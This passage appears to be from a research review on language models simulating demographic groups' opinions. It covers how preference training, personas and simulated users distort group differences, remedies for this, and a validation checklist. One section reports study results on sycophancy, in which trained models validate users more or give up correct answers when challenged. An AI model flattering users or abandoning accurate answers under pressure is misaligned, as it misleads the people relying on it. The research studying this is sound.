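The models learned something specific to each group. After DPO, other groups' models gave a group's answer slightly less often than before training. If DPO had only made the models favour answers that are popular with everyone, the values in both columns would have risen. The difference between the columns was largest for party, at 0.268, and smallest for marital status, at 0.072.

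The models therefore moved apart, but the test can't show whether they moved further apart than the groups really are. A question that splits one group 51 to 49 and the other 49 to 51 counts the same as one that splits them 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. The researchers calculated a probability for every answer, which could be compared with the survey percentages, but they scored only the most probable answer. Even after DPO, models gave their group's most common answer on only about two in five of these new questions.

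The models for all 13 groups became better at matching their group, but some improved much more than others. The next table shows results on all the test questions, averaged over the four models.

| | Match before training | Match after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% |
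| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% |

After training, the difference in how well the models matched the two parties had doubled, even though both parties had the same amount of training data. The models matched men slightly better than women before training and less well afterward. The results for education and income were too uncertain to rank those groups. These gaps measure how well the models match each group, not how much the groups' opinions differ. They may arise because some groups are more divided or hold views further from those of the untrained model, but Zhao and colleagues did not test these explanations. They also trained each model only once, so they can't rule out that chance in training affected some of the differences.

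### How a group's opinions spread to other advice

The same study tested whether the training affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Some tests used Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other readers had decided that they had. In other tests, the researchers asked the models factual questions and then asked if they were sure of their answers. None of the test prompts identified the group that a trained model represented.

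Training on Republicans' predicted preferences made all four models less validating towards the people who wrote the posts. Training on Democrats' made three of the four more validating. On the factual questions, models trained for Democrats gave up a correct answer when challenged about 10% of the time, compared with 13% for models trained for Republicans. Other measures moved in the opposite direction for the same group, so a single sycophancy score would have hidden much of the change.

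In one post, a man had taken time off work while his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. A model trained for Democrats reassured him and suggested that his employer was at fault, while the same model trained for Republicans emphasised workplace policies. The most similar training question was whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans.

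Zhao and colleagues caution that this similarity doesn't prove that the question influenced the reply. They also suggest that such results may reflect an opinion about work and family that the models learned rather than a greater tendency to please users. Even then, someone who asks for personal advice could get the view of a group's largest faction without having asked about politics.

The researchers note that tests of other group-alignment methods, including group preference optimization, usually measure only how well a model fits its group. Such tests would miss these effects.

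### What training on individual answers does

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each preference pair reflected one survey respondent's own answers, so the labels preserved disagreement between respondents. The researchers then gave each model 900 dilemmas about values such as ambition and respect for hierarchy, and compared its average scores with the country's results in an earlier international study.

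Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India. Telling the model which country its user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%. In a separate test, people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's reply over the original's 66% of the time when asked which was more typical of their country's values. That question could favor stereotyped replies, because they may seem more typical than accurate ones.

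But the trained models remained much more alike than the countries are. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, whereas the formula gives an increase in variation for a small β and an even reference model. Supervised fine-tuning preserved 30%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the training method, rather than a lack of information in the data, causes at least some of the loss.

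This result could be due to the reference model, the instruction-tuned model from which all five versions were trained. If it strongly favoured some answers, training would have left all five versions close to those answers. Training may also have ended before the models could change much. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training may explain why the models' views on gender equality hardly changed. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

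The two studies also got different results when comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning. DPO separated American groups more in one study but preserved less of the variation between countries in the other. Both results could be right, because one study measured a model's top answer to a survey question and the other measured an average score over many dilemmas. These results make it unsafe to assume that training on group preferences always exaggerates differences. It may exaggerate them on questions where the reference model has no strong preference and erase them where it does.

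### Preferences from simulated personas

Most requests to an assistant have no matching survey data, so some researchers use personas to generate the preferences. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, created 1,586 fictional Americans from census data and gave them personalities, values and habits. To produce each pair of answers, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing a persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect one persona's values. The dataset marks the rewritten answer as preferred in all 317,200 pairs. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

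Such labels would cause a problem for a group's reward model even if the personas were perfect. Suppose 60 of A's personas support the policy and 40 oppose it, and each prefers a rewrite defending its own view to GPT-4's neutral answer. A reward model trained on the group would learn that supportive and opposing answers both always beat neutral ones. Since no pair compares support with opposition, it couldn't learn from the labels which side is larger. An assistant trained with this reward model would learn to take a side, but not how often to take each one.

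Castricato and colleagues intended the dataset for testing ways to make assistants reflect the diverse values of both groups and individuals. The problem doesn't arise when an assistant adapts to one user at a time. The researchers checked the personas by asking 80 people to imitate them and comparing these people's choices with those of language models. The people and GPT-4 showed substantial agreement. But the people were playing a role too, so the test would not detect misportrayal. If a sighted person and GPT-4 share the same wrong idea of what a blind person wants, they will agree.

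Agarwal and colleagues tested training directly by generating preferences for India in two ways, with the same number of examples and the same writing procedure. Training on preferences based on invented personas reduced the model's error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for preferences based on real survey answers. This is good evidence that personas are a poorer source of information about a country's average values than survey answers. However, the test covers only one country and doesn't show whether the persona-trained model was more stereotyped or simply closer to the original model.

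### Training with simulated users

A simulated user can also talk with the assistant during training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same, including the language models that scored the conversations. Some simulators were general-purpose models told to act as users. Another was one of these models, fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

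In a test with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator beat the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of the time. The researchers also measured how many requirements each assistant met on a set of real user requests.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% |
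| Role-playing model | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with personas | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% |

Personas helped, but the assistant trained with them was not clearly better than the one trained with real opening messages. A larger role-playing model brought no gain, whereas a larger fine-tuned one did. The study therefore shows that training with unrealistic users can waste effort. However, its personas described behaviour, such as impatience, rather than demographic groups, so it doesn't measure how exaggerated group differences would affect an assistant.

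Simulated users can be unrealistically cooperative. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users but 82% to 84% with users played by leading language models. They built a simulator from human conversations and used it to train agents in eight settings. These agents did better with nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user did. Because these tests used only simulated users, they show less directly how the agents would do with people than the study by Suh and colleagues does for its assistants.

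A simulator can also provide the reward, which makes errors in its preferences more dangerous. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that small assistants satisfied more requirements when they learned from the simulator's reactions than when they learned from a separate judge. The simulator was trained for this purpose, and the test measured general usefulness. If a simulator represented a demographic group and exaggerated that group's opinions, the assistant would learn to satisfy the exaggerated opinions, with no separate judge to detect the error.

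Some researchers avoid group labels by simulating individuals. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person from their earlier messages, because people with identical demographics can hold very different opinions. The simulator's chat messages were convincing enough that people picked them over the real person's 57% of the time. However, it is easier to check whether a simulator sounds like someone than whether it shares their preferences, which are what an assistant needs.

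### When one model's output trains the next

A distortion can grow if developers use a trained model to build its successor. For example, the trained assistant may become the reference model for the next round of training. Suppose the developer collects new, accurate labels from groups A and B each round and uses a β of 1. If the first reference model gives both options equal odds, one round reproduces each group's preferences exactly, but every further round multiplies the model's odds by the group's odds again. Ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a β of 0.1, which turns 60% and 45% into 98% and 12%.

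In another version, the developer starts from an even reference model each time but takes the labels from the previous assistant's replies instead of from people. With a β of 1, the shares stay the same from round to round. With a β of 0.5, each round squares the odds from the previous round. The table shows support from A's and B's models in both versions.

| Round | Assistant becomes the reference model, β = 1 | Replies become the labels, β = 0.5 |
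|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 45% | 69% and 40% |
| 2 | 69% and 40% | 84% and 31% |
| 3 | 77% and 35% | 96% and 17% |

New survey answers would stop the growth in the right-hand column but not in the middle one, where the labels are already accurate. The figures in both columns are calculated rather than observed, assuming that training reaches its best possible result every time. The experiments on American groups and on countries each trained only one generation of models.

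Developers already use some parts of this process. Raheja and Pochhi describe a method that alternates between using the current model to generate new preference data and training it on that data. Researchers also routinely use tuned models to write training data. Zhao and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both did this, but they used real survey answers to decide which reply counted as preferred, so the models had less influence on the labels.

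Castricato and colleagues had no such check, because GPT-4 wrote the original answers, rewrote them for the personas and judged the results. They had GPT-4 rewrite its answers, instead of choosing among several of its ordinary ones, because tuned models may give too narrow a range of replies to represent a whole population. But the rewrites reflect only what GPT-4 associates with each persona, so an assistant trained on them would learn any stereotypes in those associations.

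## Methods that reduce the distortion and how far they work

### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy for flattening is to ask a model what percentage of a group would give each answer, instead of having it answer as one member after another. In tests by Jang and colleagues, this brought GPT-4o's estimates much closer to the survey results. But percentages for separate questions can't show which opinions go together in one person, and the gaps between groups may still be too wide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated the importance of demographics even when it gave probabilities.

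How well the remedy works also depends on the model. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gave four base models a group's real percentages on five similar questions, then asked for the group's percentages on a new one. On about 500 questions from Pew, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was between 0.166 and 0.186, compared with 0.178 for spreading the answers evenly over the options. The required output format may partly explain these poor results.

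Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts against exaggeration. People often correct a stereotype once they notice that they are relying on it, so one prompt explained the tendency to overestimate traits that are more common in one group than in another, and asked the model to answer with this in mind. Another showed the model its first answer along with the same explanation and asked for a revision. The last simply asked for reasons. To measure how much weight a model gives to distinctive answers, they used

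predicted mean = real mean + ε × (R − 1)

where R is how many times as common the two most distinctive answers are among Republicans as among Democrats. If R is 1.5, an ε of 1 moves the Republican average by half a point. The prompts reduced the influence of distinctive answers but did not eliminate it.

A general warning to stereotype less does not give the model the size of the real gap. Models enlarge some differences and shrink others, as in the study of musical taste, so the warning could improve the estimate for Broadway musicals and worsen the one for country music. It also does not address flattening, because a model can move two groups' averages closer together and still give every member of each group the same answer.

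### Several perspectives within each group

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer series of prompts to restore disagreement within groups. To estimate a country's answers to a question, a language model first chooses which traits matter. Age and gender are always included, and the model can add education, religion and ethnicity. Software then lists every combination of these traits, and the model removes the implausible ones. For each remaining group, the model writes a persona and several perspectives its members might have on the question. A model then reads each perspective and gives a probability for every answer. The researchers average these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

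They tested the method on 2,088 questions from international surveys covering 131 countries. With four open models, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the prompt named only the country. They also used the individual records of two surveys to reconstruct the real answers of 79% of the demographic groups. The table compares the full method with a version that generates only one perspective per group.

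| | Distance from countries' answers | Distance from groups' answers |
|---|---|---|
| One perspective per group | 0.314 | 0.381 |
| Several perspectives | 0.211 | 0.267 |

This is good evidence that the extra perspectives help, and not only because errors cancel out at the national level. The method helped most where no answer had more than 60% support. Where most people agreed, its predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of other methods, so it does not simply spread every prediction across more answers.

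But Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the gaps between groups were the right size. Their method also worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more. With accurate estimates and group sizes, weighting by size should have worked better. The group sizes are rough because the method assumes that traits are independent. If 10% of a country's people are over 70 and 30% have degrees, it assumes that 3% are graduates over 70, even if few people of that generation went to university.

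More variety doesn't always improve the results. A larger model wrote more diverse perspectives, but the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on all questions and from 0.255 to 0.310 on questions about health and the environment. Wu and colleagues warn that the personas may still contain stereotypes and that the filter may remove real minorities because they seem implausible.

### Training on real percentages

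A model could instead learn from real data how divided each group is. To make this possible, Suh and colleagues assembled SubPOP, a dataset whose training part contains 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 American groups. The model reads a group's name and a question, then gives a probability for each answer. Training minimises the forward KL divergence:

loss = sum over all answers of real share × ln(real share / model's probability)

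For group A, where 60% support the policy, the loss is zero if the model predicts 60% support, 0.31 at 90%, 1.17 at 99% and infinite at 100%. This loss is log loss minus a constant, so the objective is the same as in ordinary text prediction. The data differ because they record who answered and in what proportions.

The researchers tested the models on Pew questions that were not in their training data and on the General Social Survey, which another institution runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances for Llama 2 7B.

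| | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Group named in the prompt, no training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Trained on each group's most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Trained on the real percentages | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Human answers, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The third and fourth rows use the same questions and groups, so comparing them shows how much discarding minority answers worsens the result. Repeating each question 100 times with answers in the real proportions worked almost as well as using the percentages, at 0.107 and 0.123. Training also corrected much of the error introduced by instruction tuning. On the Pew questions, the chat version of the model started at 0.308, far worse than an even spread of answers, and reached 0.109.

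The trained model also improved on groups it had never seen. Suh and colleagues measured the distance between the untrained model's answers and the resampled human answers. Training closed an average of 46.7% of that distance for the 22 groups in the training data and 44.7% for age groups, none of which were in the data.

General improvement could produce that result even if the model ignored the group's name. The researchers therefore compared its answers for one level of education with real people's answers at every other level. The trained model's errors grew as the two levels got further apart, much as differences between real people do, while the untrained model showed no such pattern. This shows that the group's name affects the trained model's answers in roughly the right way.

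It is less clear whether the gaps between groups are the right size, because the study reports distances only for separate groups. Even the best model, Llama 3 70B, had an average distance of 0.094 on the Pew questions, which on a yes-or-no question is an error of about 9 points in a group's support. Errors of that size in opposite directions could more than double the 15-point gap between A and B. The comparison with training on the most common answer is evidence that SubPOP restores disagreement within groups, but there is no equally direct evidence that it corrects exaggerated gaps between them. SubPOP also trains on one question at a time, so it doesn't teach a model how people's opinions on different questions are related.

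### Learning how answers shift between groups

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, work directly on the differences between groups. They argue that models predict these differences better than the preferences themselves. For example, a model may fail to predict how many people like sports cars but still correctly predict that younger people like them more.

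Their training has two stages. The first resembles SubPOP and fits the model to a small sample of real answers. The second compares profiles that differ in only one fact, such as living in a city or in the countryside. It ranks the answers predicted for each profile from lowest to highest and measures the shift between scores at the same rank. It then combines these shifts across all pairs of profiles that differ in the same way. Applying the combined shift to the answers of the profile with more respondents gives a training target for the one with fewer. The model can therefore use information from larger groups when predicting a small group's answers, which reduces the chance differences that small samples produce.

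The researchers compared the methods with using the small human sample itself as the estimate, a comparison that similar studies often omit. They tested 20 questions from each of five surveys and treated each full survey's results as the truth. The table shows average Wasserstein distances, which are not on the same scale as those for SubPOP.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
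| Prompt only | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| The human sample itself | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| First stage only | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Both stages | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

With Llama, using only the first stage was slightly worse than reporting the human answers without the model. Huang and colleagues estimate that both stages together reduce the human data needed by 53% to 69%. The second stage also helped on new questions and new populations. When both were new, it reduced the distance from 0.077 to 0.071 for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.087 to 0.079 for Llama.

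The method assumes that a fact about someone has the same effect whatever their other traits. Suppose that support for a policy is 70% among white Democrats, 30% among white Republicans, 75% among Black Democrats and 60% among Black Republicans. Party makes a difference of 40 points among white people but only 15 among Black people. If most of the data comes from white people, the second stage will push the estimate for Black Republicans from 60% towards 35%. The model would then again undercount people who don't share their party's usual position. The second stage also takes its shifts from the model's own predictions after the first stage, so any exaggeration left in them could spread to other groups.

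The loss formula also penalizes flattening less than SubPOP's does, because it swaps the real and predicted shares. If the model gave no probability to the 40% of A who oppose the policy, this loss would be only 0.51, while SubPOP's would be infinite. Huang and colleagues do not report within-group variance, so the lower distances could come from better averages, a better spread or both.

### Backstories, interviews and digital twins

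Other researchers leave the model unchanged and give it more information about each person. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had base models invent about 40,000 life stories by answering open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained irrelevant text such as computer code. The researchers then asked the models for each invented person's demographic details, matched the invented people to real survey respondents, and put the whole life story before the survey question. Lengthening the stories and rejecting inconsistent answers both brought the models' survey answers closer to real people's.

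One test used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated each party's members on traits such as honesty, intelligence and open-mindedness. Kang and colleagues report the gap between the two parties' ratings and Cohen's d, which is that gap divided by the standard deviation within the parties, so dividing the gap by d gives the standard deviation. The table shows the results for ratings of Democrats.

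| | Gap | Cohen's d | Standard deviation within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, list of traits | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, life stories | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, expert analysis of life stories | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

The life stories brought the gap and standard deviation of Mixtral, a base model, closer to the human values, but the gap was still too small and the answers too varied. In the last row, GPT-4o first analysed each story from the viewpoint of experts such as a psychologist, then reasoned about how the person would answer. It produced the same gap as Mixtral but only about 22% of the human variance. GPT-4o is instruction-tuned, so the difference in variance may be due to the model as well as the method.

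The details of these fictional life stories come from what a model associates with a kind of person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who developed the method in the last row, used real people instead in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. Its answers to survey questions matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This accuracy is impressive for individuals, but it doesn't measure whether the model kept the disagreement within each group.

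In Peng and colleagues' 2025 mega-study of digital twins, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.2, even though the twins had a great deal of information about each person.

Adding detail to a persona can make a model's answers easier to predict without making them more like the real person's. Suppose that caring about nature explains 4% of the variation in people's views on a tax, but 20% of the variation in a model's answers. Adding this fact to each persona makes the model's answers more varied and easier to predict from the personas. But no prediction from this fact alone can have a correlation above 0.2 (the square root of 0.04) with people's answers. Adding more facts raises this limit only if they help predict people's answers. For the 31 facts in the European profiles, the limit was about 0.44.

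Squared error also rewards flattening, just as accuracy does. If a twin's answers have the right average and vary as much as people's do, then

expected squared error = 2 × (1 − correlation) × variance of people's answers

With a correlation of 0.2, the error is 1.6 times the variance. Giving everyone the average answer reduces it to 1.0 times the variance. A developer who tunes twins to predict individuals as accurately as possible therefore has a reason to make answers within the group less varied.

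### Matching the reward model's preferences

Better survey answers don't solve the problem in the last step of training an assistant, where even accurate scores can turn a 60% majority into near-unanimity. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model with a reward for variety. The new objective is

average score − average of ln(probability of the reply)

The second part is the entropy of the replies, which is highest when the assistant spreads its probability evenly. With only two possible replies whose scores differ by d, the best probability q for the supportive reply satisfies ln(q / (1 − q)) = d. An accurate reward model has d = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the real share of supporters, so q equals p. Group A's assistant would support the policy 60% of the time and B's 45%, even if the original model supported it 90% of the time. The researchers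 prove that entropy is the only penalty of its kind that produces this match, apart from added terms that don't affect the result.

Rewarding entropy also rewards nonsense, which makes up most of the enormous number of replies a language model can produce. The small model OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity, which is lower when the model's own text is more predictable to it, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

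Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to replies whose probability under the reference model meets a threshold, and keep the usual penalty for all others. With Llama 2 7B, this reduced the divergence between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average reply more than doubled in length.

The compromise brings back part of the original problem, because a minority view that the reference model almost never expresses falls below the threshold and keeps the old penalty. The method also matches the reward model rather than people, so it can't restore minority preferences that are missing from the labels.

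### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. For group A, one model with a weight of 0.6 could prefer the supportive reply and another with a weight of 0.4 could prefer the opposing one. A developer would train a separate assistant with each model and use the first for 60% of requests and the second for the rest. The minority's preference would still be represented even if each assistant were completely one-sided.

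To build the set of reward models, they fit the first one to the shares of people who preferred each reply, then calculate its errors. If it prefers the supportive reply, it counts as predicting 100%, so its error for A is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. They train a second model to predict these errors. This second model's predictions can't go below 0, so it gets closest to −0.4 by preferring the opposing reply as strongly as possible. They then recalculate the weights, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 in this example, and repeat these steps until adding another model no longer helps.

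Finding a perfect set for many pairs can be computationally intractable, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close, however many people there are. They built sets of eight models from four datasets. In many cases, two to four models matched the shares better than any single model that always picks one side could, and the improvement slowed after about six. The comparison counts only which reply a model prefers and ignores how far apart the scores are, but a single reward model can also represent disagreement through that difference.

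The method doesn't use group labels. To represent women, for example, a developer would have to build a set of reward models from women's ratings alone, with several women rating each pair. Even then, the set may not show which opinions are held by the same people. If half of a group prefers a reply on taxes and half prefers a reply on immigration, the shares are identical whether those halves are the same people or entirely different ones. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, though this makes the set somewhat less calibrated. A developer would have to make sure that the removed models represent views nobody should train on, and not simply an unpopular minority.

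### Improving accuracy for people with rare preferences

A reward model that adapts to each user can still be less accurate for people with unusual tastes, because its training data contains fewer examples like theirs. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by combining specialist models. They train one model on everyone's choices, then train copies of it further on the choices of people with rare preferences. For each pair of replies, the specialist for the user's preference group estimates how likely the user is to prefer the first. A final model is trained on both these estimates and the users' actual choices. It doesn't need the user's preference group as an input, but it does use an identifier and a history for each user.

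The table shows how often different models predicted the preferred reply on one of the study's two datasets.

| | Users with rare preferences | Users with common preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Model adapted to each user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Specialist in rare preferences | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO improves predictions for users with rare preferences without making them worse for other users. On one dataset, accuracy with PAFO was still 16.1 percentage points lower for rare preferences (75.0%) than for common ones (91.1%).

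"Rare" here describes preferences, not demographic groups. In this respect, the method suits the problem of dissenters within a group, who often share their demographic traits with the majority. But it predicts the choices of users whose history it has, and doesn't estimate how many members of a group hold each view. The evidence is also limited because it comes from artificial users. The researchers assigned one of five preference types to each user in the dataset above, and the preferences in the other dataset come from scores given by models.

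### Correcting estimates with human answers

A researcher who needs only an estimate can leave the model distorted and correct its results with a random sample of real people. The method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, has a simple form:

corrected estimate = average model answer for everyone + average of (real answer − model answer) in the human sample

Suppose a model predicts that 90% of group A supports a policy. A researcher asks 100 members of the group, and 60 support it, while the model predicts that 90 of the same 100 do. The researcher therefore subtracts 30 points from the model's estimate, which gives 60%. If the human sample is random, the corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the model is.

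The model contributes nothing in this example beyond what the 100 people had already said. It saves human answers only if it can predict which members of the group will disagree. If the researcher weights the model's answers as well as possible and can simulate any number of people, then

useful sample size = number of human answers / (1 − correlation²)

The correlation here is between people's answers and the model's answers for the same people, within the group. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 human answers become as informative as about 104. With 0.28, which Gemini reached across the whole European sample, they become as informative as about 109. The correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to halve the number of people needed. Huang and colleagues report a much larger reduction because their method combines information from different groups, but the method lacks the guarantee and relies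 on the assumption about how traits combine.

Researchers have to correct each group's estimate separately to correct a gap, because opposite errors would cancel out in a single correction. Estimating the real gap between A and B to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 people from each group, or about 690 with the help of a model with a correlation of 0.28. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 190 people from each group without the model and 170 with it.

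The correction applies only to the question that people answered, because the model may make the opposite mistake on another question. It also doesn't repair a reward model or an assistant.

### A check before using a group model

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity but set no thresholds for meeting them, so anyone who uses a group model has to decide how large an error is acceptable. The following check is for uses that depend on differences between groups.

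1. Before looking at any results, write down the decision, the groups it compares and the largest error in the gap that would leave the decision unchanged.
2. Choose at least 20 questions at random from the kind the model will answer, and make sure that the answers were not in its training data. Ask enough people in each group to measure the gap to the precision the decision needs.
3. For every question, compare the model with people on the size and direction of the gap, the variance within each group, and log loss. Keep the results for each group and question separate.
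4. Resample the human answers, as Suh and colleagues did, to find out how much each measure varies by chance. Use as many simulated people as real ones.
5. Compare the model with something simpler, such as a lookup table from an older survey or the new human answers themselves. If the simpler method is as accurate, use that.
6. Repeat the test with the persona's traits in a different order and with an important trait removed. If the gap changes by more than the acceptable error, the result depends too much on the prompt.
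7. If the model will train an assistant, collect many replies from the trained assistant and count how often it takes each side. Do the same on topics outside the training data, such as personal advice.

A company that buys simulated answers may not be able to run all of this itself. Esomar, an international market research association, publishes questions for buyers of AI-based services to ask their suppliers. For a group model, a buyer should also ask for the results of steps 3 to 6 for each group, and for the exact model and persona descriptions. Wu and colleagues recommend telling readers that the answers are simulated and having the people the answers are supposed to represent take part in the review.

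A model that passes on all 20 questions could still fail on up to about 14% of similar questions (with 95% confidence), so when a single answer matters a great deal, the researcher should ask people that question directly.
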